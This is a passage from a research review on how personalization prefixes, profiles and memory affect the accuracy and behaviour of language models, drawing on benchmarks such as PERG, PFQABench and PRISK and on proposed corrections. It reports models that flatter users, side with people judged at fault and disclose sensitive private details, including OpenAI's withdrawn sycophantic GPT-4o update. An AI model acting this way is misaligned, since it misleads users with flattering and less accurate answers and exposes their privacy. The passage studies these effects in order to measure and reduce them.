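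The effect also depends on the model, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares accuracy with and without ten personas, and the choice of persona mattered much less than the choice of model. Every persona helped Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 10.4 points on average. An African-language version of Qwen fell five or six points from 93.2 percent with every persona. GPT-OSS-120B, a newer reasoning model, changed by only 0.3 points.

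### Has the loss shrunk?

PERG allows one fairly direct comparison between model generations. On the same kinds of questions and preferences, GPT-4o-mini had a net loss of 6.5 per 100, compared with 0.9 for its successor, GPT-4.1-mini. Good recent models seem to lose little when given a single preference about style.

Richer prefixes still cause losses in newer models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models a profile with ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. They reworded questions from GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and MMLU to sound like something a user would ask, while keeping answers that don't depend on who is asking. The profile lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by up to 4.3 percent. That figure is the worst case, and the researchers chose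 wording that might trigger personalization, so ordinary use may cost less. Still, it shows that the loss hadn't disappeared by 2026. (The same study also tested stored conversations, which the next section covers.)

A user's mistaken beliefs may affect a model's answers more than the user's profile does. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), seven of nine models became significantly less accurate on law and philosophy questions from MMLU-Pro when the user stated an opinion about the answer. Adding personal context didn't systematically make the models agree with wrong opinions more often.

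Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hu and colleagues found that two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved on reasoning, coding and science with any persona, relevant or not, but got worse at writing, role-play and the humanities. The extra text may have prompted more of the reasoning they had learned to produce. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested two large models with reasoning on and off, and found that both applied preferences more often where appropriate when reasoning was on. It warns that reasoning may also lead models to apply preferences where they don't belong, because the models treat each preference as an instruction.

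The 12.1 percent loss on AIME is the largest in any of these studies of newer models, and it most needs a new test. The models in PrefDisco date from 2025 or earlier, and many current models score so high on GSM8K and MMLU that a small loss of ability might not change their results. Running PrefDisco's profiles on harder mathematics with current reasoning models would show whether the tax has shrunk or the usual tests have become too easy to detect it.

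## Tests that give the model a user's profile and history

Language models wrote the preferences in PERG and PrefDisco for the tests. An assistant with memory instead builds its prefix from the user's own past, which includes a lot that the user never meant as an instruction, such as a holiday, an illness or a bad investment. When the user later asks about something else, the model has to work out whether any of it is relevant to the new question.

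### How conversations become a prefix

A service can put all of a user's past conversations in front of each request, but this soon gets expensive. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried it with GPT-5.5 in *PersonaMem-v3*, and the average request came to about 417,000 tokens. They also had the model read the same history in chunks and keep a running note about the user, adding, editing, merging and removing entries. When only the note was put in front of each request, the average fell to 5,300 tokens.

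Retrieval uses even fewer tokens, at 3,600. The service stores short facts or old conversations, turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together), and adds only the few closest to the current request. The texts it adds are on similar topics but may not help answer the request. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a question about the causes of the French Revolution comes with a memory that the user enjoyed the food in Paris.

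The stored facts seem fairly accurate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines the memories ChatGPT saved about real participants. On average, 84 percent of the entries repeated some of the user's wording, although ChatGPT occasionally inferred slightly more from a message than the user had meant. The harder problem is how a model handles true facts that are irrelevant to the question.

### Factual questions beside a user's history

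The lowest factual scores come from PFQABench, a test that Sun, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026). It has 500 simulated users with long conversation histories. Each user has a personal question that the history answers and a factual question that it doesn't. The factual questions require combining several facts about the world. The researchers used half of the questions to develop a correction method and the other half to test three open models, with four ways of adding history. These are the factual scores, in percent:

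| What the prefix contains | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved conversations | 8.8 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
| Profile summary and a past conversation | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| User's messages and an analysis of how the user differs from others | 12.0 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Summary updated as the history grows | 17.6 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

These scores are very low, but it's hard to say how much of the shortfall is a tax because the results don't include a score without history. The best evidence of a tax is a retrieval experiment in which the researchers varied the share of the history they included. All three models' factual scores fell as the share grew. Some of the drop may be due to prompt length alone, since the experiment had no control with unrelated text.

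The correction method roughly indicates the missing score. It cancels the effect of the history when a detector judges that the history is probably distorting a fact, and it raised most of the factual scores to around 80 percent. That suggests a very large tax, but 80 percent is surprisingly high for small models answering such questions from memory, so the researchers may have kept mostly questions that the models could already answer. If so, the test could detect correct answers that the history made wrong but few wrong answers that it made correct, and its result would be closer to the rate of new errors than to the net loss in accuracy.

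The design also makes the losses larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for the factual questions most likely to be confused with each user's past. For every past conversation, they found the ten most similar questions. They then ranked the results by how often and how closely they matched the user's history, and drew one from the top 100. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a typical question.

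A bigger problem is the prompts' instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history" or, for the running summary, based on the summary. A model that followed this instruction might reply that the history doesn't contain the answer. The grader would mark this wrong, even though the model had lost no knowledge and the instruction didn't suit the question. Running the same test with an instruction to use the history only for questions about the user would show how much of the loss remains.

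*Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) does compare answers with and without memory, and its results are more mixed. Relevant memories generally made answers more accurate. Irrelevant ones brought no clear improvement, though the models often repeated them. But adding retrieved memories often made claims about the world less accurate, probably because models with more context made more specific claims, which gave the language model grading them more to find fault with. Answers without memory were shorter and safer, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the models saying more when they had memory.

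Sun and colleagues also tested whether these errors would affect someone learning from the model. Two small Llama models acted as students, and four larger models taught them the answers to 100 factual questions that the students had got wrong. Students with personalized teachers scored 10.5 percent lower on average. But the ordinary teachers were told to answer in detail and explain each step to a beginner, while the personalized teachers were told to answer concisely from the chat history. A student would probably learn less from a concise teacher even if the history did no harm. Applying the correction method to the personalized teachers recovered 7.0 points, which suggests that the history lowered scores too, unless the correction also canceled the instruction to be concise.

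### Does history distort what the model knows?

The PFQABench researchers think that history interferes with facts inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Adding history shifts that state:

state with history = state without history + v

Suppose the state has only two numbers, and the model answers correctly whenever the first is positive. Without history, the state is (1, 0). If the history adds v = (0, 3), the state becomes (1, 3) and the answer is still right. If it adds v = (−2, 3), the state becomes (−1, 3) and the answer is wrong. The hypothesis is that v, like the second shift, usually has a component along the directions that encode facts, so a model can't process the history without also changing its representation of facts.

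The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer state over each answer and compared the averages with and without history. The averages were less similar when the answer with history was wrong. But a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so its average state would differ whatever caused the mistake.

They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish requests where the user's history caused a factual error from requests where the history was needed. It did little better than chance on the early layers and much better on the later ones. However, the first group were trivia questions and the second were questions about the user, so the classifier may only have learned to tell these two kinds of question apart. In a layer-by-layer comparison, history made the right answer less probable mainly in the later layers. This helps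 locate the effect, but the researchers had picked examples where history led to a wrong answer, so some drop in probability was inevitable.

The strongest version of the correction subtracts v, which restores the state without history. Its success confirms that the history caused many of the errors, but it doesn't settle the question, because the model might have made them by following the prompt and looking for the answer in the wrong place.

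### Lost capability and changed behavior

Wang and colleagues' finding that a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percent comes from a larger evaluation called PRISK. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a profile, retrieved conversations, both, or neither. The conversations are synthetic and on the same topic as the question, but they don't help answer it.

Most of PRISK measures behavior. A language model judged whether answers mentioned irrelevant personal details and whether they leaned toward the user's opinions. For open questions, such as how to earn extra income, the researchers pooled the options that a model gave to 50 different users, marked which ones would be useful to each user, and counted how many of those the user received. These are the averages over all 13 models on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

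| Measure | Neither | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Not leaning toward the user's opinions | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

PRISK's abstract describes an "average degradation" of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percent. These figures are differences in points between giving the model no user information and giving it both a profile and retrieved conversations, not losses of accuracy. PRISK reports accuracy for only three models and only with a profile, so it doesn't show whether retrieved conversations make a model worse at mathematics or recall.

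An irrelevant detail about the user usually doesn't make the answer wrong. When asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right definitions and then compared GDP to crime statistics, because the user was a retired police officer. Some people would find this annoying and others would like it. Annotators rated the usefulness of the answers on a five-point scale, and the average for these questions rose from 3.1 with no user information to 3.6 with both kinds.

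Missing options are closer to a loss of capability, because someone who asks for the common options gets a less complete answer. In a case study of the question about extra income, users aged 22 or under were mostly told about surveys and small online tasks, and users in poor health were less likely to be told about consulting. Yet annotators' ratings of usefulness fell only from 4.6 to 4.3, perhaps because omissions are hard to notice.

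Leaning toward the user's opinions is harder to classify. Many of the questions ask for an evaluation of a philosopher, and the profile states which school of philosophy the user prefers. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8 percent of the responses switched sides. Questions such as Hegel's place in history have no answer key, so the switch is a change in behavior rather than a loss of capability, though it is troubling for a user who wanted an independent view. The measure also includes personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. Siding with that person is more like an error, but the model may still be able to recognize the fault.

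Most of the harm to the model's behavior came from the profile. In a statistical model that separated the effects of the profile from those of retrieved conversations, the profile lowered the score for leaving out irrelevant details by about 2 points on a five-point scale, while the conversations had almost no effect. But retrieval may often have added nothing for a question about GDP, because a router first determined from the question alone whether memory was needed.

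The results for individual models are less reliable than the averages. With a profile and three retrieved conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 15.6 for leaving out irrelevant details in the main results and 51.0 in a follow-up on the number of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 79.1 and 20.0, so their ranking reverses. The follow-up may have used different questions, but the paper doesn't explain why the scores differ.

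### Knowing when to hold back

PersonaMem-v3 also tests whether a model can leave out a true fact about the user. For example, a model asked about buying a car shouldn't give advice about the user's upcoming presentation. Other tests check whether the model avoids bringing up a sensitive event such as a divorce, respects a request not to use certain information, and stops returning to an interest it has already mentioned several times.

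Its users have realistic interests because Jiang and colleagues started with more than a million anonymized records of what people on social media liked, saved or skipped. The source dataset had already mixed the records of about ten similar people to create each user. GPT-5.5 then invented the users' biographies, messages and chatbot conversations.

Of the two models tested with both forms of memory, GPT-5.5 showed more restraint with the full history and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed more with the running note. On three tests of restraint, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4 percent with the full history and 71.0 percent with the note, while Gemini scored 57.0 percent and 69.9 percent. Much of Gemini's improvement with the note came from cases involving sensitive events, where it revealed private information 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent with the full history.

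The researchers ran an experiment, absent from PFQABench, that helps separate the effect of a prefix's content from the effect of its length. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the note lowered GPT-5.5's restraint score by 2.5 points and Gemini's by 5.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point. At least for restraint, the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

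Jiang and colleagues call the loss of restraint an "over-personalization tax", which differs from the personalization tax measured in earlier sections. Every configuration they tested had access to the history, so there is no score without it for comparison, and the tests concern tact more than knowledge. Some of the other tests do involve plain mistakes. When a user's preference had expired, GPT-5.5 still relied on it in 51.4 percent of cases with retrieval and 25.7 percent with the running note. Retrieval searches for similar topics, so it will find an old plan for a cruise just as easily after the cruise is over.

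### Conversations from real people

Simulated users can show how a model responds to a difficult case, but not how often the case comes up. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion based on GPT-4.1-mini over four months. Each of the 1,872 sessions was randomly assigned one of seven kinds of memory, ranging from a summary alone to a summary plus every past message.

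Clear references to earlier conversations, by the user or the assistant, came up about once in every 73 user turns, or 1.4 percent. In four of the five earlier memory tests that the researchers examined, the rate was between 15 and 24 percent. A prefix can lower accuracy on every request but may help with only a few. In a hypothetical case, a history raises the chance of a good answer by 50 percentage points on one request in 73 and lowers it by 1 point on the other 72. Over those 73 requests, the expected gain is 0.5 good answers and the expected loss is 0.72, so a one-point tax would outweigh the benefit. The real benefit may be larger, since a model can use information about someone without mentioning it, and people writing in a diary seldom ask questions that have a right answer.

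More history also did little for satisfaction, even though including every message made requests 22 times as long as including only a summary. Accuracy on direct questions about past conversations rose from 19.7 percent with the summary alone to 70.1 percent with the full history, but average ratings differed by less than 0.06 standard deviations. One reason is that the model seldom used what it could recall. When users referred to something from the past, the model with the full history could answer 78.8 percent of direct questions about it, but its natural reply included only 7.9 percent of those facts. All seven conditions included a summary, so the study doesn't measure how much memory helps compared with having none.

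In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations to test how models respond to new questions. Over two weeks, 38 students made an average of 90 ordinary requests each to a chatbot. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that this person was at fault in any way.

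Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 30 percent of the time. The students' conversations raised the rate by 12 percentage points, and memory profiles made from the same conversations raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and that instruction may have had more effect than the facts in them. That would fit the WikiPersonas experiments, where part of a prefix's effect seemed to come from its fixed instruction.

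Conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with the user also made some models more agreeable, raising the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama also showed the study's clearest loss of capability. It gave nonsensical replies with 38 percent of the students' histories and 55 percent of the unrelated conversations, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". Jain and colleagues excluded these contexts from Llama's main results because nonsensical replies can't usefully be called sycophantic, but a service that adds history to every request would have to handle them.

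Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants because developers don't offer them through their APIs, so the public has to rely on the developers' own accounts. The most informative is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of memory. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

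The account gives no accuracy scores with memory on and off. Such scores are hard to find for any deployed assistant, as are comparisons between the personalities that some assistants let users choose. According to the account, the problem got through because the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' response. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect a personalization tax, since users may prefer the less accurate answers.

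## How much a prefix should say and when to leave it out

Tang and colleagues left a question for future work: how does the trade-off between personalization and general capability change as a prefix says more or less about the user? They proposed varying this "level of specification" at inference, the moment when the model answers. No study seems to have done that and measured both sides. The existing experiments cover parts of the range, with different models and tests:

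| Prefix | Known benefit | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | No help with requests that depend on the user | Only the loss already in the weights |
| Tag or name | A tag did almost nothing; a famous name raised accuracy on contested questions from 52 to 64 percent | Unclear, though an irrelevant name in a prompt often lowered performance |
| One relevant preference | Most models followed it about nine times in ten or more | About 1 right answer in 100 for GPT-4.1 and 14 for Mistral-7B |
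| Short profile | Up to 67 percent on the same contested questions | Up to 4.3 percent of accuracy in three recent models |
| Full history | The model can recall events that a summary omits | Factual scores fell as the share of history grew |

These rows don't form a curve, because the figures for contested questions come from a tuned 7-billion-parameter model, while the 4.3 percent is the worst result among three untuned models. The rows also measure different benefits, such as keeping answers short and predicting which recipes Halle Berry would like.

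PFQABench comes closest to measuring both the benefit and the harm of a prefix, because it has personal questions as well as factual ones. Sun and colleagues used it to compare four ways of adding history in three models. In all three, a profile summary with a past conversation gave the best personal scores (44 to 50 percent) and a running summary gave the worst (24 to 28 percent). The factual ranking varied by model, with the running summary scoring highest in Llama-3.1-8B and lowest in Qwen2.5-7B. A prefix that serves the user better therefore doesn't have to lower factual accuracy more. But all four methods drew on a long history, so the test didn't measure the effect of adding only a name or a single preference.

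WikiPersonas has most of the material for the missing experiment. Researchers could put each of its prefixes in front of the same mathematics and knowledge questions, with neutral text of equal length as a control.

### Length, precision and relevance

A longer prefix usually contains more precise information and more that is irrelevant to the request, so most studies vary length, precision and relevance at once. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past records they gave to Qwen3.5-9B. The six tasks included tagging films, rating products and writing headlines the way a particular user would.

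| Records | Added tokens | Quality index | Answers worse than with no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.15 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 97.56 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 560 | 98.45 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 918 | 98.71 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1,755 | 97.93 | 31.7% |

The first record brings more than half of the gain from five records, and also more than half of the harm. Ten records give a lower average than three and make almost a third of the answers worse. (The index is only good for comparing these rows, since a nearly identical five-record setup scores 92.2 elsewhere in the paper.)

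The harm here is a worse headline or a wrong film tag, so it isn't an alignment tax. But Hu and colleagues' expert descriptions had a similar effect on MMLU, where even the shortest description caused most of the accuracy loss. If this pattern is general, shortening a prefix prevents much less of the loss than leaving it out.

Retrieval puts the most similar records first, so the last five of ten records are less relevant than the first five. The drop at ten may therefore come from lower relevance rather than length. To separate the effect of relevance from that of the user's identity, Liu and colleagues swapped records between users and measured how much the history raised the log-probability of the user's real answer. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token. Swapping in closely matched records from other people reduced the gain to 0.024, and swapping the whole history for someone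 else's reduced it to 0.005. Some of the benefit therefore comes from relevant examples, even when other people wrote them.

Relevance seems to matter less for the loss of accuracy. In PERG, most models lost about as many correct answers with five irrelevant preferences as with one relevant preference.

A prefix's precision affects who benefits from it. With the vaguer prefixes in WikiPersonas, the shared model did best for the personas whose preferences untuned Zephyr already predicted well, but this link weakened as the prefixes became more precise. A vague prefix may therefore be least helpful to the people the untuned model serves worst. The effect of precision on general capability is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have varied precision while keeping length and relevance fixed.

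Liu and colleagues also built a controller, a small model that decides how much history each request needs. It starts with an empty prefix and up to 20 retrieved records. At each step it estimates the value of adding each remaining record, taking later additions into account, and it stops when no addition looks worthwhile. With each term rescaled, it tries to maximize

value = gain in likelihood + 0.4 × gain specific to this user − 0.1 × length

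The controller's prefixes averaged 510 tokens, compared with 931 when the prefix always held five records, and accuracy at identifying citations rose from 64.5 to 68.6 percent. When the researchers forced the controller to add three more records after it had stopped, the answer got worse in 35.9 percent of cases, and the extra records were worthwhile in only 9.9 percent. It stopped too early in 8.8 percent of audited cases and too late in 10.7 percent. All six tasks depend on the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controller would leave the prefix empty for an algebra problem.

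### Dropping the prefix for objective questions

Tang and colleagues suggest running requests about objective facts without a prefix. A service would need a router that classifies each request by whether its answer depends on the user, and adds the prefix only if it does. This can recover the accuracy lost by adding the prefix, but not the accuracy already lost in tuning.

Suppose that a prefix improves 30 percent of requests by 10 points each and makes the other 70 percent worse by 4 points each. Always using it gives an average gain of

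0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points

A perfect router would give 3 points. A router that makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time for each kind of request gives

0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 4 = 2.42 points

This router keeps most of the benefit, but the result depends on how common personal requests are. The MemUse diary study found references to past conversations at a rate of one in 73. If only that share of requests gained 10 points from the prefix and the rest lost 4, the same router would lower the average by 0.27 points, and the service would do better to drop the prefix. To break even, the router would have to add the prefix to no more than about 3 percent of the requests that don't need it.

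The calculation also assumes that a point of fit to someone's taste is worth as much as a point of accuracy, but no experiment establishes their relative value. If each lost point of accuracy counts double, always using the prefix changes from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 2.6, while the router in the first example still gains 2.14.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler substitute for a router. They had five models first reason about whether the profile and memories were necessary, and then answer. Averaged over the models, this check recovered about four-fifths of the loss in the models' ability to leave out irrelevant details, but only two-fifths of the loss in independence from the user's opinions and less than a fifth of the loss in useful options. The profile apparently stayed in the prompt while the models answered, so it could still influence which options they offered. Removing it would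 prevent that. The experiment has no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the check restores lost knowledge or reasoning.

Some requests are hard to route because they are both factual and personal. Someone with kidney disease who asks how much protein to eat needs an answer based on medical facts, but which facts apply depends on the user. A router that treats this as a general nutrition question would drop the kidney disease, the most important line in the profile. It might also drop the information that a user is a child, even though including that information made several models safer.

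A prefix may add little even when a request depends on the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without the user's profile preferred the answer written without a profile 62.5 percent of the time. When shown the user's real profile, the evaluator still preferred that answer 54.8 percent of the time. Scrambling the profile removed 57 percent of this 7.7-point drop, so much of the rest may come from seeing any profile at all. Profiles also became less useful as the conversation revealed what the user wanted, so a router could use the prefix early in a conversation and drop it later.

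### Answering first and adapting afterwards

Pref-Aligner, from Okite and colleagues, keeps the preference away from the model until it has an answer. It calls the same model twice:

1. The model answers the question without seeing any preference.
2. The model receives the question, its answer and the preference, with an instruction to edit the answer only if the preference is relevant and not to solve the problem again.

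If someone likes short explanations, the second call can cut a worked solution down to its result. The model has already solved the problem by then, so it doesn't have to fit its reasoning into one sentence.

The researchers measured "robustness error", the share of originally right answers that either become wrong or fail to follow a relevant preference. Pref-Aligner reduced it in all four models they tested:

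| Model | Preference in the prompt | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

With Pref-Aligner, Llama3-70B's breakage rate fell from 5.6 percent to 1.1 percent (the paper also gives 1.3). The share of answers that stayed correct but ignored the preference, which is robustness error minus breakage, rose from 3.4 percent to a little over 5. Pref-Aligner therefore kept more answers correct but followed the user's preference slightly less often.

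Pref-Aligner also loses the corrections that preferences would have made, since its first call should produce the same answer as a prompt without preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, preferences corrected almost as many answers as they made wrong, so Pref-Aligner would make the model more consistent but not much more accurate.

The second call adds time and expense, and light editing suits some preferences better than others. It can shorten an answer or change its tone, but a beginner who needs a solution without calculus may need a completely different one, and writing it brings back the risk that the method was meant to avoid. Similarly, a list of steak recipes gives the editor little to work with if the user asking for dinner ideas is vegan. Okite and colleagues tested Pref-Aligner only on multiple-choice questions, which seldom require such a rewrite.

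### Removing the effect of history inside the model

Sun and colleagues used PFQABench to test Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), a correction that leaves the history in the prompt and adjusts the model's internal state.

The researchers first choose a layer of the model to work on. At each layer, they measure the perplexity of the right answer (how unexpected it is to the model) with history and without it, and calculate

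relative change = |perplexity with history − perplexity without| / perplexity with history

They do this for questions where history made the answer worse and for questions that needed history, then pick the layer with the largest and most consistent change. They train a detector on the states at that layer. For each new request, the detector estimates the probability p that history will make the answer worse.

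The last step changes the state, h. As before, v is the shift that history caused. With τ as the threshold for intervening, the hard form is

new state = h − v if p ≥ τ, and h otherwise

The soft form makes a graded change instead of removing v:

new state = h + γ(p − 0.5)s

Here γ sets the strength and s is a fixed direction. To find s, the researchers average the states for factual questions that the model gets right without history, then subtract the average for personal questions that it gets right only with history. If γ is 2, a p of 0.9 adds 0.8s and pushes the model toward factual recall, while a p of 0.1 subtracts 0.8s and pushes it toward using the history. The mixed form removes v when p reaches the threshold and uses the soft formula otherwise.

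With retrieved conversations in the prompt, the scores in percent were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, personal | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Qwen2.5-14B, personal | Qwen2.5-14B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.6 | 8.8 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Hard | 25.6 | 80.8 | 34.0 | 80.8 |
| Soft | 36.0 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 | 36.0 | 80.0 |

The mixed form looks like a very good tradeoff. In Llama, it gains more than 70 points on facts and loses less than one point on personal questions. But its advantage over the hard form is puzzling. If both used the same threshold, they would remove history from the same requests, and the soft adjustment would have to recover 9 points on personal questions, when on its own it added only 0.4. The two forms probably used different thresholds, so we can't tell from the table how much the soft adjustment contributes.

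In Llama, performance seems to depend more on the detector than on the direction s. Replacing the detector with random guesses lowered the average of the personal and factual scores from 57.6 to 31.0, while replacing s with a random direction lowered it only to 52.4. But if the detector only separates trivia from questions about the user, a simple text classifier might do that just as well and drop the history before the model runs. The main comparison doesn't include such a classifier, so it's unclear whether working inside the model has any advantage.

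FPPS also has practical drawbacks. Finding v requires processing the request twice, with and without the history. The service needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out models available only through an API, and each model needs its own detector and direction. Results were weaker for Qwen2.5-14B with a running summary, where the mixed form raised the factual score from 25.6 to only 58.0.

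### Personalizing during decoding

The main experiments with decoding-time methods haven't measured the tax, so they don't show whether leaving the weights unchanged avoids it. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two preferences by running one model with two prefixes. One copy, the draft, proposes a few tokens, and the other, the judge, checks each one. If the draft gives a token probability q and the judge gives it probability p, the judge always keeps the token when p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, the method draws a replacement from the tokens to which the judge gives a higher probability than the draft does. The copies then swap roles.

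Suppose only two words are possible. The draft gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the judge gives them 30 and 70 percent. The draft proposes the first word 60 percent of the time and the judge keeps it half of those times, so it appears 30 percent of the time. The second word appears the other 70 percent. These are exactly the judge's probabilities, and the researchers prove that this holds in general. The blend of preferences therefore comes from swapping the roles. Every token still comes from a model with a preference in its prompt, so any accuracy lost by adding the prefix is probably lost here too.

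Zhang and colleagues report reward-model scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and use GPT-4 to judge which answers better fit preferences such as "creative" or "vivid". The average reward score rose from 0.87 to 0.93, and harmlessness hardly changed. None of these measures would show whether the model had become worse at mathematics or factual recall. Rezk and colleagues' experiments with guided decoding also lack a measure that would show this.

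### Personalization as an aim or as a limited adjustment

How much loss is acceptable depends partly on what personalization is for. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalization should be the normal aim of training. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, training on the pooled ratings favors directness and serves the minority badly. People with unusual tastes in tone, detail and formality are badly served on all three.

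One objection to personalization is that developers should improve reasoning and factual accuracy first. Gârbacea replies that the two goals don't conflict, because small adapters add little overhead, and that for many uses "personalization *is* performance". A model that explains a diagnosis in terms the patient can't follow has failed, however well it scores on medical exams. This is a good argument against judging assistants by benchmarks alone. But low computing overhead doesn't ensure that a model stays accurate, and the experiments with separate models and prefixes show that the two goals sometimes do conflict.

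Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat user preference as a soft aim, which a system should pursue only within limits set by truthfulness, safety and privacy. They mainly criticize adding all aims into one score. Suppose a reassuring false answer gets 9 for preference and 3 for truth, and a plain true one gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for preference and 0.3 for truth, the false answer wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If the system first rejects every answer below 7 for truth, the true answer wins whatever the weights are.

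Zhou and colleagues also prove that no fixed weights can work if the same scores require different choices in different situations. A user's preference for confident answers can determine the style of a bedtime story, but it shouldn't determine how an assistant describes an uncertain drug dose. The system therefore has to recognize the situation before it applies any weights, which is the same problem a router has to solve.

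The two positions are closer than they sound, because Gârbacea would also keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone, and lists style, tone and length as clearly suitable for personalization. But PERG shows that a harmless preference about style can make a model get a fact wrong, which is a problem for both positions. A rule about which preferences to allow won't prevent these errors, because they are unintended effects of preferences the rule would allow.

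They differ more on what a service should do by default. If personalization is the aim, the service keeps the prefix on unless there is evidence that it does harm, whereas if it is a limited adjustment, the service adds the prefix only when a request needs it. Gârbacea recommends training stable tastes into the weights, but a service may still have to choose a default, since it can switch off a user's LoRA adapter for a single request just as it can drop a prefix. Neither paper proposes how much accuracy a user may knowingly trade for answers they like better. Someone who finds long explanations exhausting might reasonably accept one extra mistake in a hundred, but would need to know about the trade to agree to it.
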